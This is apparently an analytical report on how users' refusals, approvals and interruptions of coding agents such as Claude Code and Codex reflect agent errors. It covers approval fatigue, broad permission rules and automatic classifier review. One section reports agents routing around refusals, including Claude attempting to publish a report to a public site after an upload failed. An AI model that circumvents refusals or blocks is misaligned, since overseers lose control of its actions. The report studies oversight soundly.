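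These results don't transfer directly to coding agents. A programmer can ignore a completion by continuing to type, and the students ignored about 36 suggestions each. An agent's permission prompt pauses the work until the user answers, so refusing it is more deliberate than ignoring a completion. Each completion also changed a single line that the student was already looking at, while an agent may change many files before the user looks at any.

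### Bugs that pass the checks

In an experiment with an actual coding agent, many people accepted faulty code even when they tried to check it. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks and an agent that wrote its code directly into the file. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a bug but passed the automatic checks. In one, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

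Participants fixed the hidden bug in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Carelessness explains only some of the failures, because in 65 of the 71 tasks people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Often the extra check could not have exposed the bug. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal the missing refunds. Participants had to try a charge followed by an equal refund, or find the mistake by reading the code. Five times, participants produced a result that exposed the bug but did not realise what it meant.

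People who missed a bug were usually confident, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failed tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 study of people checking records of AI agents' actions on a computer, participants also missed small but important errors and reported more confidence in the agent when they did. Asking users how sure they were would therefore identify few of the cases where they should have objected but didn't.

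Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden bugs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. If this pattern holds in real projects, a skilled programmer's approval is better evidence that code works than a beginner's, but it is still weak evidence. Success also varied with the type of bug, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

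Almost everyone responds to a failure when tests make it obvious. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course. The study's system put small bugs into correct AI-written code, warned students to expect mistakes and showed them the failing tests. Students did nothing in only about 1% of their first responses to a planted bug.

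After a planted bug, 68% of students' first responses were direct edits to the code and 31% were new prompts. When the AI's code had failed without a planted bug, often because the student's request was unclear or incomplete, 45% were edits and 52% were new prompts. The typical repair of a planted bug changed only four characters. A coding agent's log of refusals and messages would not record such a repair if the user made it by hand, so these logs may underrepresent small bugs even when users catch them.

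### Measured approval fatigue

About 17% of Anthropic's testers refused a planted command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. These rates come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. If the refusal rate was never higher than 17%, the overall average of 13.6% implies that the later group had at most about 300 testers, of whom about 15 refused. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5% figure is uncertain.

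Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the planted command at random, which is a more serious problem. If the command appeared after a fixed amount of time, testers who approved everything instantly would have answered more prompts by then, and would look tired even if they had been careless from the start. Assigning the position at random before each session would remove this problem, as long as testers did not drop out before reaching the command.

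Records from real projects show a similar decline. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests (proposed changes that need approval before they are merged). Reviewers approved 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Between the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience and the tenth where they had the most, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

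Yu and colleagues could not measure code quality, however, so reviewers may have objected less because the agents were improving. Planted errors help with this problem because a dangerous command remains dangerous however many good ones came before it. They do not fully separate tiredness from trust, since someone who has just seen 50 harmless commands may reasonably expect another. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

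A visible failure may make people careful again, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs when the previous task had failed its checks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had six people, so this is only suggestive. If the effect is real, a cluster of objections after an obvious failure may partly reflect closer attention, even if the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

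Showing participants fewer prompts did not lead them to deny more oversteps in Yan's experiment. A third group of 44 participants saw only ten prompts each, including all seven oversteps, and denied 54% of the oversteps, compared with 60% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. But 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so this result is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to the hundredth prompt of the day.

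### What a refusal or its absence meant

The same answer carried different information in the three experiments that planted commands, actions or completions.

| Study | What a refusal showed | What the absence of a refusal could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The tester stopped a dangerous command, but there is no matching rate for harmless commands | The tester did not read the command, did not understand it or did not care about a test environment |
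| Hutchison and colleagues | The student ignored, edited or deleted an unsuitable line, perhaps without recognising the mistake | The student missed the error, or planned to fix it later |
| Yan | The participant distinguished oversteps from required actions fairly well | The participant missed the overstep, or welcomed it |

Even careful users can approve a dangerous action if they can't tell from the prompt what it will do. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt displayed a command without making its effect on the files clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so its experiment could not measure how often users miss a danger that isn't visible in the prompt.

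## Permission prompts in real use

Tool makers can count how people answer real permission prompts, although they cannot plant dangerous commands in their customers' projects. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts. By August its figure was 97%, so the share refused had fallen from 7% to 3%.

Anthropic did not explain the fall. Neither article gives the number of prompts, the period covered or how prompts that users dismissed without answering were counted, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. If the fall is real, the agent may have been proposing better commands, users may have been reading the prompts less, or the mix of users may have changed.

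The difference changes the result of the worked example, which used the August refusal rate of 3%. At that rate, a refusal multiplied the chance that a command was dangerous by about 4.5. If users refuse 7% of prompts and still catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the paid testers did, a refusal multiplies that chance by only about 1.9.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI staff's use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have required a user's approval under the manual setting. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and rejected seven, and the agent stopped to ask a user only three times. The 99% approval rate is the automatic reviewer's, so it doesn't show how often people would have refused.

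### Why users refuse so many plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is 13 times the rate for individual permission prompts. Anthropic thinks the gap suggests that people scrutinise plans but approve commands with little thought. That is probably part of the explanation, but an attentive user would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless.

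The two refusals also serve different purposes. A user who refuses a plan keeps planning and tells the agent what to change, so refusal is the normal way to ask for a revision. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another agent that offers only two responses to a plan, approve or revise, so a user who wants one small change has to pick the same option as a user who thinks the whole plan is dangerous. In Claude Code, users can also correct the plan themselves in a text editor, so a plan they approve may have been wrong when the agent presented it.

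One task can produce several refusals. If users had a 39% chance of rejecting each version of a plan and always approved one in the end, they would see an average of 1.6 versions per task. A user who asks for three small revisions adds three refusals to the count, even though the agent may have been on the right track from the start.

Plans also show users what they most often object to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working.

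| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A plan describes the direction, approach and scope of the work in ordinary prose before it starts, while a prompt to run one command mid-task usually reveals much less about them.

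Finally, *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that one software company added a planning mode because its developers wanted to check the agent's strategy on complex or high-stakes tasks. If Claude Code users choose plan mode for similar reasons, the 39% comes from harder tasks than usual and from people who had already decided to review the agent's plan. Users who had to approve a plan for every small task might refuse far fewer.

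### Error or preference

Suppose the online shop's agent proposes to delete the discount module and drop the discount table. One developer might refuse because last year's orders still depend on the table, and so catch a consequential error. Another might refuse because they want the work split into two commits, and a third because they just remembered a requirement they forgot to mention. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers involve agents in writing plans partly to expose assumptions and missing details, so these developers expect the first plan to be incomplete.

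The refusal alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the user's next message often would, as would comparing the refused plan with the one the user finally approved. If only the order of the steps changed, the user was probably expressing a preference. If the revised plan no longer touches the production database, it's worth finding out why the first one did.

A single plan refusal is weak evidence of a serious error because users refuse plans so often. By the same formula as for commands, a refusal could multiply the chance of danger by at most 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, even if users caught every dangerous plan. If one plan in 20 would lead to a consequential error, at most 13% of refused plans would be dangerous. For individual commands, the maximum multiplier is about 33, although the planted-command experiment suggests that the actual one is far lower.

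Plan refusals might still help predict later trouble. A user who rejects four versions of a plan may be working with an agent that doesn't understand the project, and the approved version could still reflect some of that misunderstanding. Anthropic's figures can't be used to test this because they don't link refused plans to later outcomes.

### How rules thin out the record

According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

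Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written at least one this broad.

Trębacz and colleagues report the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its approval checks off.

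A broad rule removes prompts regardless of how dangerous the command is. The developer may still see a prompt if the shop's agent tries to delete a folder with the ordinary delete command, but the rule allows a short Python script that deletes the same folder to run without a prompt.

Other users turn prompts off altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had used that setting or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once, a figure that does not describe a typical session because it includes people who did so only once.

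Many teams may not log or audit their coding agents' actions. Only 41 of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported doing so.

### What zero refusals means

A session without refusals is normal even if the user reads every prompt. Suppose a quarter of sessions have no prompts, the rest have ten each, and users have an independent 3% chance of refusing each prompt. About 74% of the sessions with prompts will have no refusals. Overall, about 80% of sessions will have no refusals, and in nearly a third of those the user never saw a prompt.

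These numbers are simplified. Users can change the setting partway through a session, and by default Claude Code stops before a few extreme actions, such as deleting the user's home folder, even when the user has bypassed permission checks.

An analyst should therefore count the prompts that people answered as well as the refusals. A user with the average 3% refusal rate would have about a 5% chance of refusing none of 100 prompts, so zero refusals out of 20 is unremarkable, but zero out of 300 is odd. For interactive sessions, Claude Code's decision log shows both answered prompts and refusals. A tracing feature that is off by default also records how long each tool call waited for a permission decision.

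| What the log shows alongside zero refusals | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|
| Only decisions made by rules or settings | Nobody had a chance to refuse |
| A handful of approvals by the user | There are too few answers to tell |
| Hundreds of approvals, most within a second or two | The user probably did not read most of the commands |
| Hundreds of approvals after longer waits | The user may have checked the commands, or may have been away from the keyboard |

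None of these records shows that the agent made no dangerous proposals. The last comes closest, but someone would still have to review a sample of the approved commands.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

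Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, and concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

The percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and serious harm occurs in 63 of each. The safety systems flag all 126, along with some harmless sessions. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those will contain serious harm. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because attempts that the classifier blocked also look suspicious, only 2.4% will. The published gap could therefore appear even if both settings were equally safe. Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag or what share of each kind of session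 it flagged.

Users had also chosen their settings. Auto mode began as a research preview in March and became generally available only on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), so everyone using it in May and June had opted in or worked for a company that had. Some people switch back to manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes production changes. If many users follow this advice, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because more of them involve systems where it is possible.

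Another difference may have the opposite effect. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions also contain more actions, each session gives the agent more chances to do damage, so auto mode would look worse in a per-session comparison than in a per-action one.

Errors by the grading model matter less if it makes the same mistakes in both groups. For example, if it wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in each group, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a larger ratio than the published one. But a bias towards one group could create a gap. The grader might treat a user's click on "approve" as a request for the action, or count harm that the classifier had blocked. Anthropic does not say how it handled these cases or whether it hid the permission setting from the grader.

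It also gives no session counts. With 1,000 sessions in each group, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. With 100 in each, the same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For these reasons, the comparison is weak evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents, though it is better evidence that serious harm occurs in sessions that people supervise. Even in those sessions, a person may not have approved the harmful action, because about half of command-line users had rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic did not report how many of the harmful sessions contained an earlier refusal, so these figures don't show whether refusals gave any warning.

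### Habit and deadlines

Interviews help explain why people approve so many prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August, and on a survey based on the main interview findings. Of the 115 people surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, social media and referrals, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

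About 48% of the 107 respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70% also said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the other answers. They may mean that they care about permissions in general, or they may be describing how they would like to behave.

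One interviewee said that when he has three hours to deliver something, he reads nothing, tests the result and ships it if it works. The researchers conclude that tool makers should not treat repeated approval as proof that a user wants the same decision in future. Because users may approve commands without reading them, approvals are also poor evidence that the commands were safe. If a team stops reading prompts just before a release, its refusal rate will fall when mistakes may be especially harmful.

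Developers who review code carefully don't reliably take the same care with permission prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to report more approval without close review.

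The survey ran in August and September 2026 and relied on developers' self-reports. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding many that were completed implausibly fast. The survey's percentages may not hold for developers in general, but its comparisons between careful and less careful reviewers are still informative.

Refusals can be as ambiguous as approvals. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it himself. His refusal would look like an objection in the log even though he agreed with the agent. Among respondents, 56% said they would never grant an agent administrator access, and 23% said the same of permission to delete files. These users will refuse such requests whether or not the command is a mistake.

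### When the agent tries another route

The interviewee who prefers to do his own deletions had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he felt it had found a way around his refusals. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

Agents are often designed to look for alternatives when an action is blocked. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the automatic reviewer's denials. The alternative can also be worse than the original action. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public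 code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it.

Refusals are hard to count because an agent may retry a refused action in another form. An agent that tries four versions of the same bad idea may get four refusals for one misunderstanding. Another may be refused once and then carry out the same action through a Python script that the user's permission rule allows. The refusal in the second session was an early warning, but the user had no further chance to act on it. An analyst who finds a refused deletion should check whether the file still existed at the end of the session.

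The researchers suggest that tools should let users refuse either a single action or a whole approach. A user could then forbid anything that requires reading a password, instead of only blocking access to one password file. From records of these refusals, analysts could also tell whether the user rejected a badly chosen command or the goal behind it.

### After automatic review became the default

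On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it, although some saw a one-time offer to switch. By late September, auto mode had become the general default (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). In October, Anthropic announced a similar change for most of its other Claude apps.

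The change removed most of the decisions that had produced the 3% refusal rate. In auto mode, the agent reads files and edits most files in its working directory without review, and the classifier checks most shell commands and network requests. Auto mode suspends the broad rules for Python and similar interpreters, so the classifier also checks commands that users had let through. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists some cases in which the user still decides, such as actions covered by a rule that always requires a prompt.

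Some of the remaining answers also change settings. The first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside its working directories, the user can refuse and block all such reads from then on, which prevents every later prompt of the same kind. In the manual setting, a shell command's prompt may now include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so one approval can end most of the prompts in a session.

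Users can also overrule the classifier by finding a blocked action in a list and approving it, which lets the agent try again. The approval suggests that the block was a false alarm, but the user may also have been impatient to finish the task.

Automatic denials could partly replace refusals as a warning sign, but they need the same caution. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial by the classifier, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, and at that rate about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would contain at least one wrongful block. Gusto would have to review the blocked actions to find out how many of the denials were useful.

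Anthropic does not appear to have published a refusal rate for the months since the change. Any new figure won't be directly comparable with the earlier 3%, because users now answer fewer routine prompts.

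## Interruptions and user experience

With fewer prompts to answer, a user who dislikes what an agent is doing has to stop it mid-turn, which is often too late to prevent a single quick action. Liu and colleagues found that the median tool call in GitHub Copilot takes 166 milliseconds, and a deletion at that speed would finish before anyone could react. But the median turn lasts about a minute, so a user who notices one bad action may still prevent the next.

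### More freedom and more interruptions

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models. To see how habits change with experience, Anthropic looked at all interactive Claude Code use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and measured experience by number of sessions.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The increase is only four percentage points, but it nearly doubles the rate, and it occurred among users who also gave the agent more freedom. The Decoder, a technology news site, nevertheless concluded that experienced users don't intervene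 much more often.

Anthropic's main explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, some objections that would once have been logged as refusals are now logged as interruptions.

The change of habit would have to be very strong to explain the whole rise. Suppose the interruption rate depended only on whether a session used automatic approval, and every session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of sessions with automatic approval rose from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with permission prompts and 21% in sessions with automatic approval. A gap that large is hard to believe, so something else probably contributed.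 Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show how large the gap really is, but Anthropic's article doesn't include them.

Experienced users may also have better judgement about when to step in. If so, the turns they interrupt should contain more errors than the turns they leave alone, by a wider margin than for new users. Anthropic suggests this explanation but does not test it.

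Experienced users may also interrupt more often because they take on harder tasks. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people interrupted more often when the goal was more complex. Harder tasks can also mean longer turns, which give the user more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, would interrupt once per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt slightly less often per action.

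The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions averaged about five or more sessions a day. Few people use a coding agent that heavily, and those who do may have interrupted often from the start. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show whether individuals change how often they interrupt.

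Anthropic adds that its default settings pushed new users towards approving every action, which kept their early interruption rate down. Auto mode is now the default, so new users see far fewer prompts, and the 5% figure may be out of date.

### Why users interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions, together with the surrounding sessions, and group them by reason.

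| Reason for interrupting | Share | Could it mark an agent error? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes, but the user may have left something out of the request |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Sometimes, if the agent did more than the user had asked for |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Probably not |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% | Probably not |
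| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |
| Reasons Anthropic did not list | 32% | Unknown |

The first two reasons account for 49% of interruptions, and the three that probably don't involve an error account for 19%. Even if all the others followed an agent error, the share would be 81%, and the real figure is probably much lower. If half of the interruptions in the first two groups followed an error, and the unlisted reasons divided as the listed ones do, about 36% of all interruptions would follow one.

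Many of those errors would be minor. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of sessions recorded by open-source developers, gives an example. A user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

None of the five reasons Anthropic published is about preventing damage. Anthropic listed only common reasons, so users may also have interrupted to stop a dangerous command, but presumably less often than to change the requirements. A third of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they stepped in to stop risky commands, but that includes everyone who ever does so, and such interruptions could still be rare.

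The grouping also depends on how Claude interpreted the sessions, because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data. The reason for an interruption is usually clear when the user writes a correction, but it can only be guessed when the user stops the agent and leaves.

### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in Anthropic employees' Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of difficulty and judged whether each task had succeeded.

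Both trends are what one would expect if interventions tracked errors, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives people less reason to step in and finishes more tasks. But better models could produce both trends even if interventions were a poor guide to errors in any particular session. Staff may also have learned to write clearer requests, or become more willing to leave the agent alone. The two figures don't appear to cover the same sessions, since the success rate is for the hardest tasks only. Anthropic says that this rate doubled but doesn't give the rate itself, so it might have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

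Interventions also seem to include more than interruptions. If users interrupt 9% of turns, a session with 5.4 interruptions would be 60 turns long, but a typical session in Anthropic's expertise study had about four turns. The internal count therefore probably includes ordinary follow-up messages. Fewer of these messages could mean that staff had less to correct or that they asked for less in each session.

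The customer figures show why a company can't interpret its own trend in interruptions without knowing who its users are. Interruptions could fall because the agent has improved, then rise as the same developers gain experience, even if the agent keeps improving. A more useful test would compare sessions from the same month, with similar tasks and users, to see whether those with more interventions failed more often.

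### Whether agents or users stop the work more often

An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and that the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Baumann and colleagues found that in their dataset's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted more often than Claude Code stopped to ask.

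| Data | Turns the user interrupted | Turns in which the agent stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, users with around 10 sessions | 5% | Not given |
| Anthropic, more experienced users | About 9% | Not given |
| Anthropic, most complex tasks | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| SWE-chat, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote | 3.5–5.2% (4.5% overall) | 3.0–3.2% |

The two sources roughly agree about users but disagree about agents, probably mainly because they count different things. The reasons Anthropic gives for Claude stopping include offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials (12%) and seeking approval (11%). An agent can do any of these by ending its turn with an ordinary sentence.

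Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions the agent asked through a tool that shows the user a question with a set of answers. Their dataset contains 8,601 calls to that tool and about 229,000 user prompts, or about one call for every 27 prompts, which is close to the rate they report. If the agent ended a turn by writing "Should I also update the tests?", this method would miss the question.

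Whether Claude's rate is higher than the users' depends on which of its stops are counted. If the reasons above applied equally to the most complex tasks, counting only stops to clarify a vague request would lower Claude's rate from 16.4% to about 2%, well below the users' 7.1%. Also counting stops that offered a choice between approaches would bring it to about 8%, slightly above the users' rate.

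The two sources also cover different sessions. Anthropic's figures cover interactive Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. SWE-chat runs from January to September 2026 and includes only developers who chose to log their sessions in public projects. About 16% of its sessions come from the logging tool company's own project. If a user throws away everything the agent did, the session never reaches the dataset, so SWE-chat probably misses some of the interruptions that followed the worst failures.

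Some of the interruptions in SWE-chat are probably plan refusals. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan for approval, although such presentations make up only 0.1% of all its tool calls, or about 3,000 in the whole dataset. If users interrupted 4.5% of turns, they stopped roughly a third to a half of those plans, depending on how many of the prompts came from Claude Code. Claude Code users refuse a similar share of plans (39%), so an analyst who added SWE-chat's interruptions to a separate count of plan refusals could count the same objection twice.

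The interruption rate in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. This is some evidence that delegating more does not by itself make people interrupt more. However, the number of projects more than tripled between the April and September releases, and a steady influx of new users could have hidden a rise among long-term users.

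Baumann and colleagues also inspected the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. One of the two most common problems was a user interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. However, the model that assigned the ratings was told to weigh heavily how a session ended and to treat an abrupt stop as a bad sign, so an interruption at the end would lower the rating by itself. The finding therefore doesn't show that interruptions predict failure.

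Data from other tools adds little. Liu and colleagues used Copilot's records of cancelled turns to help predict how long a session would then stay idle, but the cancellations contributed little to the prediction. They had no measure of the quality of the work, so they couldn't check whether cancelled turns contained more errors. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode contain at least one interruption, but it counts the times the tool stopped to ask the user, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

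### How expertise affects success and recovery

The number of sessions someone has completed is a poor measure of how well they understand a task. Anthropic's expertise study, published in June 2026, tried to measure that understanding directly. It covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user or Claude more often corrected the other. The rating applied only to the task in the transcript, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they could say exactly which rules a reconciliation script had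 to enforce and notice when it mishandled an unusual case.

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. It counted a session as troubled if there was clear evidence of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts at the same thing or a dissatisfied user. It called a troubled session abandoned if the session failed and the agent wrote no code. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

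| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

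Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. Users therefore seem to need a working knowledge of the subject to steer the agent well, and deep mastery adds only a little more.

The study can't show that experts correct the agent more often, because its expertise ratings depend partly on whether users correct the agent. The success figures have a similar weakness. When a session goes badly, the user may give confused instructions and Claude may do more of the correcting, so the failure could make the user look like a novice. An independent measure of expertise, such as a short test before the session, would avoid this problem.

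Anthropic found that experts hit trouble less often than other users. This result is harder to explain away because Anthropic counted a user's complaints about the output as evidence of trouble, which should make sessions with demanding experts look worse.

The recovery figures also cover different kinds of problem for novices and experts. The estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top, which suggests that experts get stuck on harder work. If harder problems are also harder to recover from, the table understates the experts' advantage. But novices who get stuck on routine problems may have an unusually poor grasp of the work, which would make the table overstate that advantage.

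### The same interruption from a novice and an expert

Suppose a user stops the online shop's agent while it is rewriting the checkout page. A user who knows the tax rules might write that the agent must subtract the discount before calculating sales tax, and anyone reading the log can check this claim against the code. A novice who stops the same turn may write only "What is it doing?" The novice may have sensed the same mistake, or may have been puzzled by a harmless test run.

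An expert's interruption is therefore usually better evidence that the agent made an error, but the advantage is smaller if the expert also interrupts more often. By the formula used earlier for refusals, an interruption can raise the estimated probability of an error by a factor of at most 20 if the user interrupts 5% of turns, and at most 11 if they interrupt 9%. For their interruptions to be equally informative, the user who interrupts 9% of turns has to stop 1.8 times as large a share of the faulty turns as the user who interrupts 5%.

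Skilled users may well be better at spotting and stopping faulty turns. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers were about 3.4 times as likely as beginners to fix a hidden bug. If the same ratio held for stopping faulty turns, an interruption from an advanced programmer would be nearly twice as informative as one from a beginner. This is only an illustration, because both groups were very small and were checking finished code.

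An interruption shouldn't carry the same weight just because the user has long experience with the tool. Frequent use of agents brought no advantage in that experiment, and the 9% rate is for people with many sessions, regardless of skill. An analyst deciding whether to trust an interruption should look at the user's instructions in that session rather than the age of their account.

A lack of interruptions is as ambiguous as a lack of refusals, even when the user is an expert. Someone who lets the agent run with full automatic approval may not have been watching it work, for example because they were in a meeting.

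A novice's interruption may be a worse sign for how a session will end than an expert's. If the interruption means that the session has hit trouble, the chance of a verified success is about 4% for a novice and 15% for an expert. After an expert's interruption, a reviewer can start with the action the expert stopped and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. After a novice's, it makes more sense to check what was left in the project at the end of the session. If the novice gave up before the agent wrote any code, there is little to inspect. A lasting defect is more likely when the novice stops the agent, can't explain what is wrong and accepts the next version.

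## Pushback in recorded sessions

Users who let an agent finish its turn can still object in their next message, for example by saying it changed the wrong file. In SWE-chat, a public dataset of recorded sessions, such pushback follows about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times the rate of interruptions. This percentage depends on who reads the messages and what they treat as an objection.

### Finding objections in transcripts

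Baumann and colleagues set interruptions aside and give every other user message in SWE-chat one of four labels.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing context, corrects a misunderstanding or changes the direction of the work | "You changed the wrong file" |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the agent's work without proposing a specific fix | "Undo that" |
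| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | "The tests are failing" |
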